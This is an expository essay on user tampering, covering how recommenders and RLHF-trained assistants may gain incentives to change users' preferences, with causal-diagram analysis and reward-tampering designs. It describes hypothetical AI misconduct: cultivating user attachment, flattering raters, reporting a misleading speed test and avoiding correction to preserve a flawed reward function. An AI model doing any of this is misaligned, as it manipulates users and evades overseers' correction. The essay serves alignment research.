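# User tampering: why AI systems rewarded through users' later judgments gain incentives to change the user

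## How a person's later judgment becomes an AI system's reward

User tampering occurs when an AI system changes a user's preferences, beliefs or habits because the change raises the system's later reward. It can happen wherever a system learns from people's reactions to it. A video app that learns from watch time can score better by finding videos that suit a viewer, or by changing the viewer so that they watch more of what it offers. A chat assistant that learns from ratings can improve them by giving better answers or making the user easier to please. Researchers developed much of the theory for recommender systems, which choose what appears in a feed, and only part of it applies to assistants built on large language models.

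### Reward, policy and horizon

In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the program to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The usual mathematical model of this is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the situations that can occur), a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each such step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on what came before. A policy is the program's rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed.

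Training searches for a policy with a high expected total reward. If r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on, then the total over a horizon of H steps is r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{H−1}, and later rewards don't count. Many systems instead use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the further off they are, so the total becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35. A system with a horizon of one step is called myopic because it optimizes only the current step's reward. A myopic chess program rewarded for capturing pieces would take every pawn it was offered, while one with a longer horizon might give up a pawn to win a queen.

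In chess, the state is the position on the board. When a system serves people, the state also includes their tastes, moods and beliefs, because these help determine what happens next. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues are unusually explicit about this in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Composer is the software company Cursor's coding model, and they count both the programmer who directs it and the computer that runs its commands as part of its environment. They train on real users because the programmer is much harder to simulate than the computer.

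The person therefore both provides the reward and can be changed by the system's actions. A chess program cannot increase its reward this way, because no move changes the rules that determine who wins.

### From clicks to reward

*Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a short-video recommender whose action is to recommend a video and whose reward is a weighted sum of the play time, likes, shares and comments that follow. The designers set the weights by studying how each kind of response relates to the time people later spend in the app. The weight on a like therefore roughly reflects how well it predicts later use, which need not match how well it indicates enjoyment.

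*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) bases its reward on play time, which is the most plentiful signal in short video and closely tracks how long people stay in the app. Longer videos get more play time regardless of quality, so the system ranks each play against the same user's plays of videos of similar length and uses the rank as the score.

Engineers know that such signals are only proxies for satisfaction, and some platforms now ask viewers directly. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, trained a deployed recommender at the Chinese video company Kuaishou on answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears during playback, after at least seven seconds or half the video, on about 0.5 percent of views. Viewers click on fewer than 2 percent of these prompts, so the company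 gets responses on fewer than one view in ten thousand. The answers measure what viewers think better than clicks do, but they reflect viewers' tastes at that moment, which months of recommendations may already have changed.

Recommenders have traditionally been myopic, according to Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, but training them for long-term engagement, usually by reinforcement learning, was a growing trend when they wrote. "Long-term" can still be short by human standards; *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a reward horizon of 4 to 10 hours for the reinforcement-learning component that YouTube tested in its recommender.

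### From comparisons and ratings to reward

Users' judgments also become part of an AI assistant's reward, but through more steps. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes them. Developers start from a model trained on large amounts of text and fine-tune it on examples of good responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. OpenAI tries to capture in those signals whether users like a response, as well as whether it is correct, helpful and safe.

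People cannot rate every response that training produces, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict human verdicts. The common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from comparisons. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe a version that Meta used for its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators see a conversation with two possible replies and pick the more engaging one. The reward model gives each reply a score, and the difference between the scores implies a probability that an annotator prefers the first reply to the second:

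P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two replies have equal scores, the annotator is equally likely to prefer either one. A reply that leads by one point has about a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and one that leads by two has about an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the annotators' real choices as well as possible, and the chatbot is then trained to score highly. The formula doesn't account for why an annotator preferred a reply, so flattering the annotator can earn the same credit as informing them.

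Annotators are paid to judge conversations they took no part in, and some developers would rather learn from users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this for Meta's assistant with the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1 percent of replies get one. They trained a model on a million examples, oversampling replies with hearts to make up a tenth of the data, to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart. They then used that probability as a reward alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with user retention. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8 percent higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. Han and colleagues call the heart a practical proxy for satisfaction.

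Nie and colleagues were warier of such signals, although engagement was their stated goal. They tried several, including whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and found the data noisy even after heavy filtering. They ended up using two, continuation and thumbs-up, and only to select examples for fine-tuning. The annotators' comparisons remained the main reward.

All of these verdicts are later judgments, because the person gives them after the system has acted, when it may already have changed the person. An annotator judges a reply within moments of reading it. Composer's users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit, and Jackson and colleagues expect the wait to grow as the model takes on longer tasks. A longer delay leaves more room for change, but even a single reply can influence the person judging it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI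 Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that ordinary RLHF can reward a model for using flattery, an air of authority or omissions to persuade annotators to pick its answer.

### Influence, incentive and learning

Social media companies typically design their content-selection algorithms to maximize the probability that a user clicks on what appears. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that such an algorithm can do better by changing people's preferences, so that their clicks become more predictable, than by showing them what they already like to click on. If a reader clicks on one political article in five, with no visible pattern, the algorithm can't get much above one click in five, whatever it shows. If the same reader comes to click on nearly everything from one camp, the algorithm can show that camp's articles and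 get a click almost every time. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm would push users towards extremism, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

The argument conflates three claims that need different evidence: that the algorithm influences its users, that influencing them increases its reward, and that it has learned to influence them.

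Influence is any difference a system makes to how a user develops, and it is nearly unavoidable. As Carroll and colleagues put it in their 2022 paper, a company that chooses a recommender is implicitly choosing how to affect its users' moods, beliefs and preferences. Their 2024 paper defines influence by comparison with a policy that always does nothing. A policy influences the user if it changes the probabilities of the different courses the user's evaluations might take over time. This definition applies whether or not the difference is large, bad or useful to the system.

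Under the 2024 paper's definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the user. This definition is broad because it includes influence that is only a side effect of good work. Suppose an assistant is rewarded for correct tax returns, and its users learn some tax law by reading them. The best policy changes the users, but the change doesn't increase the reward. Tampering requires a narrower kind of incentive, where changing the user is itself a way to raise the objective. Causal diagrams are a tool for distinguishing the two kinds. Russell's selector has the narrower kind if its objective counts the clicks that come after the change. If the objective counts only the next click, making the reader more predictable next month does nothing to raise it.

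A system that would gain from changing its users must still learn to do so. This doesn't require a theory of the human mind or anyone's intent. If actions that happened to shift users led to more reward, training will strengthen those actions. But the shifts must actually occur during training, and their effect on reward must be large enough to detect amid random variation. Russell's account of what has already happened looks weakest here. Changing what a person wants is hard, and the gain comes late and is mixed up with the effects of everything else in the person's life, whereas the gain from serving present tastes is large and immediate. Some apparent cases are also milder than they look, since a recommender that introduces someone to a new channel may collect clicks for months without changing what they want. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative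 influence on preferences occurs in practice. Russell's reasoning shows that a far-sighted click-maximizer could get more clicks by changing its users, but measurement is needed to establish whether deployed systems have learned to do so.

A recommender can only choose from the items it has, so it benefits when users' tastes match those items. An assistant writes each reply for the user, so it probably benefits more from a user who judges leniently than from one who is predictable. In an example from the 2024 paper, Alice asks her assistant to keep her off unhealthy food, and the assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction. Reassuring her about her health produces more satisfaction than months of encouraging her to eat well, so Alice ends up eating badly and sincerely content.

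### An assistant scored every week

Alice's story has no numbers, but much of the theory depends on them, so here is an example with invented scores. Each week, an assistant either helps plainly or cultivates the user's attachment to it. At the end of the week the user gives a score, which is the assistant's reward. The user starts out critical. One week of cultivation wins the user over permanently, but only from the following week, so the user is still critical when scoring the week of cultivation.

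| | Plain help | Cultivation |
|---|---|---|
| Critical user | 6 | 3 |
| Won-over user | 6 | 9 |

Does training on these scores favour winning the user over? If it does, is the resulting 9 a sign that the assistant is serving the user well?

A rule that an AI system should never change the person who judges it would be too strict. A good teacher changes what pupils can appreciate, and a therapist may change what a client wants from life, and both are usually judged by the person they have changed. Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that beneficial influence may be the main point of educational assistants and therapy chatbots. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) treats changing preferences as a normal part of becoming a person, since newborns lack the rich, culturally informed preferences of adults and seem to absorb them at least partly from the people around them. He still worries about a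 machine that gradually changes someone's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and he compares this to the way culture and propaganda bring people into line with existing power.

The scores in the table can't distinguish good influence from bad. The same table could describe a piano teacher choosing between playing through favourite tunes, in place of plain help, and a week of scales, in place of cultivation. A reluctant beginner gives the scales a 3, but the week of scales turns the beginner into a committed pupil, who gives them a 9. Every number is the same, and most people would say that the teacher did well. Carroll and colleagues found the same with their example of a system that can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist. When only the story is changed and the mathematics stays the same, the influence can look desirable. Distinguishing the teacher from the assistant requires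 something beyond the scores, such as how the change came about or whether the person's earlier or later judgment ought to count.

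## Reading incentives to change the user from a causal diagram

A causal influence diagram shows which quantities can affect which others. Before training a system, we can look for an incentive to tamper with users by drawing this diagram and searching it for a path from the system's choices, through the user, to the reward. Influence diagrams were originally developed to help people make difficult decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict how a machine learning system will behave if training optimizes it for a given objective.

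### Nodes, arrows and the model behind them

The diagram has three types of node and two types of arrow. A square decision node stands for something the system chooses, and a diamond-shaped utility node stands for a quantity that training maximizes. A round chance node stands for anything else that matters, such as the user's opinions. A solid arrow into a chance or utility node means that the first variable may affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision node means that the system knows the first variable's value when it chooses. Arrows may not form a loop, so anything that changes over time needs a new node for each time step. For example, the user's opinions before and after seeing a post are two separate nodes.

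Everitt and colleagues draw a causal diagram of a recommender that picks posts to get clicks, using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect clicks both directly and by influencing the user's later opinions.

A diagram like this contains no numbers. A structural causal influence model supplies them by adding three things. First, every variable gets its own source of randomness to represent whatever the diagram leaves out. Second, a probability distribution gives the chance of each random value, with the sources independent of one another. Third, every variable except the decision gets a function that computes its value from its randomness and its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The function for the user's later opinions would take in the original opinions, the posts and its own random value.

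The decision gets its function only when the system adopts a policy. The model then determines the probability of every outcome. It also lets us answer counterfactual questions by keeping the random inputs the same, setting one variable to a new value, and recomputing every variable downstream of it.

### The instrumental control incentive

A system might benefit from controlling variables it cannot affect. For example, the recommender would get more clicks if its users had arrived with different opinions, but no post can change the opinions they arrived with. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a narrower concept, the instrumental control incentive, which covers only variables that the system's decision can affect.

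The definition isolates the part of a decision's effect that passes through one variable, X. Let X respond as though the system had made some other decision d, let everything else respond to the actual decision, and see whether the expected total utility changes. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*,

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

where U is the total utility under π* and both expectations take as given what the system observes when it decides.

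The invented assistant that gets a score every week can illustrate this over three weeks. Only the first week's choice is treated as the decision. The later choices are fixed: the assistant keeps cultivating a user it has won over and gives a critical user plain help. Plain help in the first week then leads to a total of 6 + 6 + 6 = 18, and cultivation to 3 + 9 + 9 = 21. Cultivation is optimal because it loses three points in the first week but gains six over the next two by changing the user. If the assistant cultivated the user in the first week but the user's attitude developed as though it had helped plainly, the user would stay critical and the total would be 3 + 6 + 6 = 15. Because this differs from 21, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's attitude.

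Such calculations need numbers that nobody has for real users. Everitt and colleagues prove that we can read part of the answer from the arrows alone. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if we can follow the arrows forwards from the decision through X to a utility node. Such a route is called a directed path. "Admits" means at least one set of functions and probabilities that fits the diagram produces the incentive.

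One half of the proof covers diagrams with no path from the decision through X to a utility node. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X is the same under d as under the actual decision. If no path leads from X to a utility node, changing X doesn't change the utility. In both cases the two expectations are equal, so there is no incentive. The other half shows how to build a model with the incentive for any diagram that does have such a path, so no test based on the arrows alone could rule out the incentive in more diagrams.

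In the recommender's diagram, the user's later opinions lie on such a path, but not the original ones. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the incentive might lead the recommender to start with posts that stir strong emotions, since it may get more clicks this way if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

### One rating after three weeks

Suppose the user rates the assistant only once, at the end of the third week. In the diagram, square nodes A₁, A₂ and A₃ represent the help in each week, round nodes θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ represent the user's state at the start of each week, and a diamond node R represents the rating. The user's state includes whatever affects their judgment, such as standards, beliefs and attachment to the assistant.

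A solid arrow runs from each week's help to the rating because the rating covers all three weeks of work. Another runs from θ₃ to the rating because the user gives the rating in their third-week state. Solid arrows also run from each week's state and help to the next week's state. Dotted arrows run from each state to the same week's help, on the simplifying assumption that the user's messages reveal the state. Six directed paths lead from the first week's help to the rating.

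| Path | Through the user's state? | How the first week's help affects the rating |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ → R | No | The user rates the first week's work |
| A₁ → θ₂ → θ₃ → R | Yes | The help changes the user, who then gives the rating |
| A₁ → θ₂ → A₂ → R | Yes | The assistant adapts its second week's work to the changed user |
| A₁ → θ₂ → A₂ → θ₃ → R | Yes | The adapted help changes the user again before the rating |
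| A₁ → θ₂ → θ₃ → A₃ → R | Yes | The change lasts, and the assistant adapts its third week's work to it |
| A₁ → θ₂ → A₂ → θ₃ → A₃ → R | Yes | The adapted help changes the user again, and the third week's work adapts to that |

Every path except the direct arrow passes through the user's state, so the diagram admits an incentive to change that state. Not all five of these paths amount to tampering. If the last arrow comes from θ₃, the reward depends on the judgment of the user whom the assistant has changed. If it comes from A₂ or A₃, the change can raise the reward through the assistant's later work.

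*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule for that case. If every path from a variable to the utility passes through one of the system's own later actions, the system's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative about something else. If an outside examiner with fixed standards rated the work instead of the user, the arrow from θ₃ to R would disappear, and the assistant could no longer gain by making the user lenient. It could still gain by teaching the user to explain more clearly what the work has to achieve.

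### The missing user in a recommender's diagram

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) applies the path test to recommenders that use reinforcement learning. It starts from the diagram that follows most directly from a Markov decision process. The state Sₓ at step x is the system's record of recent behaviour, such as the number of clicks on each category of article over the last hour, six hours and day. The system uses this record to choose a recommendation, Aₓ. The record and the recommendation determine the next record, Sₓ₊₁. The reward, Rₓ, comes from comparing the two records, which shows whether the recommendation succeeded.

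This diagram has no node for the user, because the decision process represents everything about the user through the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the diagram naive and show the problem with two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a media platform. Both have received the same three articles about student politics and clicked on all of them, so the system may well have identical records for them. Alice clicked because politics interests her, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. If the system now recommends an article on federal politics to both, the naive diagram implies that they are equally likely to click, although Alice is plainly more likely to.

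Something outside the record must therefore affect the next state. Kasirzadeh and Evans add a hidden variable, θ, for the interests that a user's observed behaviour doesn't capture. They draw an arrow from θₓ to Sₓ₊₁, and another from Aₓ to θₓ₊₁ because what people read may change their interests.

The story of Alice and Bob supports only the first of these arrows. It shows that hidden interests matter, and they would matter just as much if no article ever changed them. The second arrow rests on the general plausibility of media changing people's interests, and Kasirzadeh and Evans don't propose a precise model of how this happens. With both arrows in place, a new path appears:

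Aₓ → θₓ₊₁ → Sₓ₊₂ → Rₓ₊₁

The current recommendation changes the reader's interests, which affect whether the reader clicks the next recommendation, and that click is the next step's reward. So the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on θ. Applying the same test to the naive diagram could not have revealed this incentive, because the test only covers variables in the diagram and the naive one omits θ.

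Kasirzadeh and Evans treat paths that run only through the recorded states, such as Aₓ → Sₓ₊₁ → Rₓ, as intended and safe. That seems too generous, since a misleading headline gets its click along exactly that path. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner example. A recommender knows whether a viewer prefers comedy or drama, and it can show comedy, drama or something addictive. The viewer watches anything that matches the preference and anything addictive, so always matching the preference and always showing addictive material are both optimal. No arrow leads from the recommender's choice to the viewer's preference, so the path test correctly finds no incentive to change it. Yet the second policy is manipulative, which shows that a system can exploit users as they are even when it has no incentive to change them.

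Kasirzadeh and Evans also give a variant of the diagram for rewards that depend on something outside the record, such as how long the user stays on an article. It adds a second hidden variable for how the user tends to respond, which recommendations can also affect. This variant is closer to the situation of an AI assistant, whose reward is a rating that depends directly on the user's own standards.

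### "Learnable" and "exploited"

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* for a recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect θ at some time step. Such a goal requires both an instrumental control incentive on θ and a particular influence on θ that increases the expected reward.

The second definition concerns the policy π that training actually produced. Let π′ be the policy that the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on the user's later preferences. The recommender *exploits* user tampering if and only if π and π′ make different recommendations in at least one state. A recommender can exploit tampering only if tampering is learnable, but it may fail to learn it even then.

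The second definition can be tested in a simulation like Kasirzadeh and Evans's, because a programmer can delete the arrow from recommendations to preferences and train again to get the counterfactual policy π′. Nobody can do this with real users. Even in simulation, the two policies must be compared carefully, because training runs can differ by chance and the definition counts even a difference in a single state.

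A more serious problem is that the definition applies whatever the reason the policies differ. In an example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, clickbait gets a better response at first but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, so a far-sighted recommender learns to avoid it. In the counterfactual world, clickbait does no such damage, so π′ serves it all the time. Because the two policies differ, the recommender counts as exploiting user tampering, even though it has learned to keep its users' trust. The definition would also cover the piano teacher who assigns scales.

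### From a path to an actual incentive

If a causal diagram is correct and has no directed path from the system's decision through the user's state to the reward, then changing the user cannot be a means of raising the reward, however capable the system is. If there is such a path, the incentive is possible but not certain. Everitt and colleagues state in their paper on reward tampering that a diagram can establish only the absence of instrumental goals, never their presence. An arrow means only that one variable may depend on another. For example, if nothing the system does affects a particular user's standards, the diagram still contains the path, but the system has no incentive to change them.

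An instrumental control incentive may not be worth acting on. If the weekly example lasts only two weeks and a critical user gives cultivation a 0 instead of the table's 3, plain help in the first week leads to a total of 6 + 6 = 12 and cultivation leads to 0 + 9 = 9, so the best policy leaves the user alone. The incentive still exists under the formal definition, which considers whether the user's attitude affects the total but not what the assistant gives up to change it. If the assistant gives plain help in the first week but the user's attitude develops as though the assistant had cultivated it, the total is 6 + 9 = 15 instead of 12.

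Ward and colleagues propose a test for why a system took an action. The system intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good, had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the three-week version, the assistant cultivates the user and scores a total of 21. If plain help were also certain to win the user over, it would lead to a total of 6 + 9 + 9 = 24, and the assistant would have no reason to start with cultivation. The assistant therefore intended to win the user over. In the two-week version with the score of 0, an optimal assistant never cultivates a critical user, so it has no such intention.

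Ward and colleagues prove that their notion has the same path criterion as the instrumental control incentive, so a researcher can't distinguish the two from the diagram's arrows alone. A researcher who can change the environment and watch whether the system adapts can sometimes distinguish them by the system's behaviour.

The method depends on the diagram having the right arrows. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit in *Agent Incentives*, and two others: diagrams do not show the relative strength of incentives, and they are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. They add that designers often know the relevant arrows because they chose the objective. This is true of the arrow from clicks to reward, but designers do not choose how a reply affects what its reader will value next month.

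*Discovering Agents* (2022) offers a way to derive the diagram from experiments. The experimenter changes how one variable works and checks whether the system's decision rule changes in response, as a mouse would change its route through a grid if the cheese began appearing somewhere else. This method is guaranteed to recover the correct diagram only if the system responds optimally to every such change and the experimenter can make each variable depend on its parents in any way. Both conditions are reasonable for software in a simulator, but no experimenter can choose how a person's tastes respond to what they read.

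### When the system decides more than once

The path criterion applies to diagrams with one decision, which can be a single action or the choice of a complete policy at the start, but the assistant in the three-week diagram chooses three times. The usual remedy is to fix a policy for the later choices, which turns them into ordinary chance nodes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this separately for each action, fixing the policy that the system currently expects to follow afterwards.

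Whether an analyst finds an instrumental control incentive can depend on what they hold fixed. In the original weekly example, the assistant would go on to cultivate a won-over user, and changing the user's attitude was worth six points. If the assistant is instead certain to give plain help in the second and third weeks, the user's attitude no longer affects the total, because won-over and critical users both give plain help a 6. The instrumental control incentive then disappears, although the path remains in the diagram. An analyst who assumes that the assistant will behave well later can therefore wrongly conclude that it has nothing to gain by behaving badly now.

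A criterion that handled all the decisions together would avoid this problem. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) provides one for a related question, whether a system would benefit from knowing a variable before it decides. It leaves instrumental control incentives to future work. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) proposes causal games, which allow several agents and several decisions, as the basis for a general theory of incentives.

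More recent work has mostly used the diagrams for other purposes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) models the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) draws on structural causal influence models and causal games to develop a new framework for decision processes.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) contains the recent result closest to user tampering. It applies the path criterion to each step of a longer task. Its training method reinforces an action only for its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of its usefulness, without waiting to see what happens. The paper proves that ordinary reinforcement learning creates a control incentive on every later state and reward, whereas this method limits the incentive to the current step. Within that step, the system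 still has an incentive to make a human overseer believe that the action will turn out well. Changing the overseer's beliefs in this way would be a short-range form of user tampering, because it would be rewarded immediately.

### Side effects

All of these tests ignore changes to the user that earn the system nothing. Carroll and colleagues' broad definition of an incentive for influence counts them. In symbols, let ξ = (θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1}) be the course, over H steps, of whatever affects a person's evaluations. The incentive exists if

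P(ξ | π*) ≠ P(ξ | the policy of doing nothing)

for every optimal policy π*.

Carroll and colleagues show how the 2024 definition differs from the instrumental control incentive with an objective that rewards only the randomness of the system's actions. A recommender with this objective does best by picking items at random, which may well change what its users like. In the diagram, arrows run from the picks to the objective and to the users' tastes, but none runs from the tastes to the objective. No path to the objective passes through the users, so there is no instrumental control incentive. But if random picks do change people's tastes, every optimal policy changes them, and the objective creates an incentive for influence under the 2024 definition.

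Carroll and colleagues describe their 2024 definition as the broader of the two. It is broader for side effects, but it can also exclude incentives that the other definition includes. In the two-week example with the score of 0, there was an instrumental control incentive on the user's attitude, although the best policy was plain help throughout. If plain help leaves the user just as critical as no help would, the optimal policy has no influence on the user, so there is no incentive under the 2024 definition.

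Predicting whether users will change requires the broader definition, since a change that nobody was optimizing for can do as much harm as any other. The narrower definition is better for predicting what happens if users resist. If users became immune to the random recommender's effect on their tastes, it would go on picking items exactly as before. But a recommender that gains reward by changing tastes would lose reward, and further training would favour any other method of changing tastes that worked.

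A designer can rely on the narrower definition only to the extent that side effects tend to be harmless. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call this condition stability. A part of the world is stable if actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think critically when influences pull them in many directions, but they note that proving stability in any particular case is an open problem.

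The broader definition also has a practical weakness, which is that almost any objective for a useful assistant will meet it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no test with limits on how much preferences may shift. It compares how preferences develop under the system's policy and under a baseline policy, and caps the shift both at each step and in total. A user could then learn some tax law from an assistant without the system exceeding its limits, although someone still has to choose the baseline and decide how much change is too much.

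## Tampering with the reward and tampering with the user

A designer can know that an assistant's choices affect its reward through the user without knowing how to remove the resulting incentive. Researchers first tackled a simpler version of the problem, in which a system might corrupt the program that calculates its reward. They found several designs under which the system gains nothing by corrupting the program. Whether these designs also protect users depends on how much a user resembles such a program.

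### Corrupting the scorer or its information

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues distinguish two reward functions. The intended function would score a system by how well it does the task its designers have in mind. The implemented function produces the scores the system receives, and is usually a program that people may train or update with feedback. If Θ* is the intended function and Θₜ is the implemented one at time t, the system receives R(Sₜ; Θₜ) in state Sₜ, while the designers care about R(Sₜ; Θ*).

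Designers hope that the two functions will agree, at least eventually, as long as certain conditions hold. Typically, the system must not alter the program's code or interfere with the feedback. A system tampers with the reward function if it changes the implemented function by breaking one of these conditions. Rats did something similar in a 1954 experiment, in which researchers put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The rats could press a button to switch on the current, and they became so addicted to pressing it that they forgot to eat and sleep.

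A system can also leave the reward function (RF) alone and corrupt the information that reaches it. Everitt and colleagues call this RF-input tampering. In their hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. The function still rewards arrival, but it receives the wrong location.

A user's later rating likewise depends on what the user values and what the user knows about the outcome. Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to speed up a web page and rates the work a week later. The assistant could tamper with the function by persuading the programmer that tidy code matters more than speed. It could tamper with the input by reporting a speed test run on an empty page. Either way, the rating rises while the page stays slow. Showing the programmer the true loading time would correct the misleading report, but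 it wouldn't restore the programmer's original standards.

With real people, the two kinds of tampering can be hard to tell apart. When Alice's assistant reassures her about her health, she may wrongly come to believe that she is well, or she may stop caring whether she is. Her ratings would rise in either case.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare designs in a small grid. An agent, the field's word for a system that acts to maximize reward, moves one square at a time and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. Two tiles on the grid hold the weights that determine the reward at each step:

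Rₜ = w_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + w_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each weight is either +1 or −1 and flips when the agent steps on its tile. The weights start the wrong way round, so rocks earn reward and diamonds lose it. A user stands on another tile and corrects both weights when the agent visits. The designers assume the agent won't walk around the user or step on the weight tiles.

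A standard agent maximizes whatever reward it receives, so its best plan is to set both weights to +1 and then gather rocks as well as diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it earns 2 points per step, while the intended function would give 0.

In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy, now called current-reward-function optimization, for programs that can rewrite their own code. At each step, the agent predicts where a plan would lead and scores the prediction with its current reward function. A standard agent at time k maximizes the sum of future rewards R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Θₜ is the reward function's parameters at time t. This agent instead maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), so changing a parameter later does not raise the score it gives a plan now.

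The reward function may still change, however, and the agent will then pursue a different goal. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency (TI) and distinguish agents by whether their plans take it into account. In the grid, the TI-considering agent starts with a reward function that favours rocks. Visiting the user would make it gather diamonds instead, which is a bad outcome by its present function, so its best plan is to avoid the user and gather rocks. It has no incentive to inflate its reward, but it does have an incentive to preserve its reward function, including any mistakes in it. An assistant that treated its user's present values this way would have an incentive to stop the user from changing their mind. Carroll and colleagues call a similar outcome reward lock-in and warn that it can hinder important changes in a person's values.

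The TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would pursue its current reward function to the end. Changing the function doesn't affect any plan's score, so the agent has no reason to seek or avoid a change. In the grid, the direct route out of its starting corner runs through the user's tile. The agent takes it, the user corrects the weights, and the agent gathers diamonds. But the agent is only indifferent to correction, so if the user had not been on its route, it might have kept gathering rocks.

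The training algorithm may determine which kind of agent a designer gets. Q-learning values an action by assuming that the agent will then take the actions that look best, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that this method may naturally ignore time inconsistency. Some variants of SARSA, a related method that values an action by what the agent actually does next, may take time inconsistency into account.

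Direct learning removes the implemented function from the agent's objective. The agent tries to maximize the intended function, which it doesn't know, and treats what the user provides as evidence about it. Corrupting the evidence can't change the intended function. If a direct learner knows that the user is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are the goal and gathers them. It would ignore a data source it knew to be unreliable.

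A counterfactual agent pursues the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). If an agent must maximize the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't change that reward. If it must maximize the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. If it must maximize the reward that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on, writing in the envelope doesn't help. In the grid, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would lead to a function rewarding diamonds, so it gathers diamonds.

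### What the designs assume

These results depend on assumptions, each of which rules out certain arrows in the causal diagram.

The implemented function must be *private*, meaning it cannot directly affect the state of the world. This assumption fails if other agents can inspect the function, because changing it might then convince them that its owner will cooperate.

The functions must be *uninformative*, meaning that they don't help to predict the next state once the present state and action are known:

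P(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ, Θ₁, …, Θₜ) = P(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ)

The diagram must have no arrow from the intended function to the state. This requirement fails if the user's actions reveal their wishes. For example, a user who wants diamonds might start clearing rocks out of the way. The TI-considering agent might then gain by altering its function just to learn from the user's reaction.

Finally, the functions must be *state-based*, meaning that the score for a given moment depends on the state of the world at that moment, not on which function the agent has by then. People's values often break this rule. A smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes, and a religious believer may want to keep believing. An assistant that served such wishes would have a reason to shape what its user wants later.

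| Design | Behaviour in the grid | Incentive that remains | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Makes both weights +1 and gathers everything | Changing the function to raise the reward | None |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | Preserving the present function | Private, uninformative, state-based |
| TI-ignoring | Passes the user and gathers diamonds | None concerning the function | Private, state-based |
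| Direct learning | Visits the user early and gathers diamonds | Making the user's data more informative | The same three, applied to the user's data |
| Counterfactual | Gathers diamonds | Making the real function more informative about the counterfactual one | Private, uninformative, state-based |

An incentive to gather information sounds harmless, but Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might pursue it by forcefully interrogating the user.

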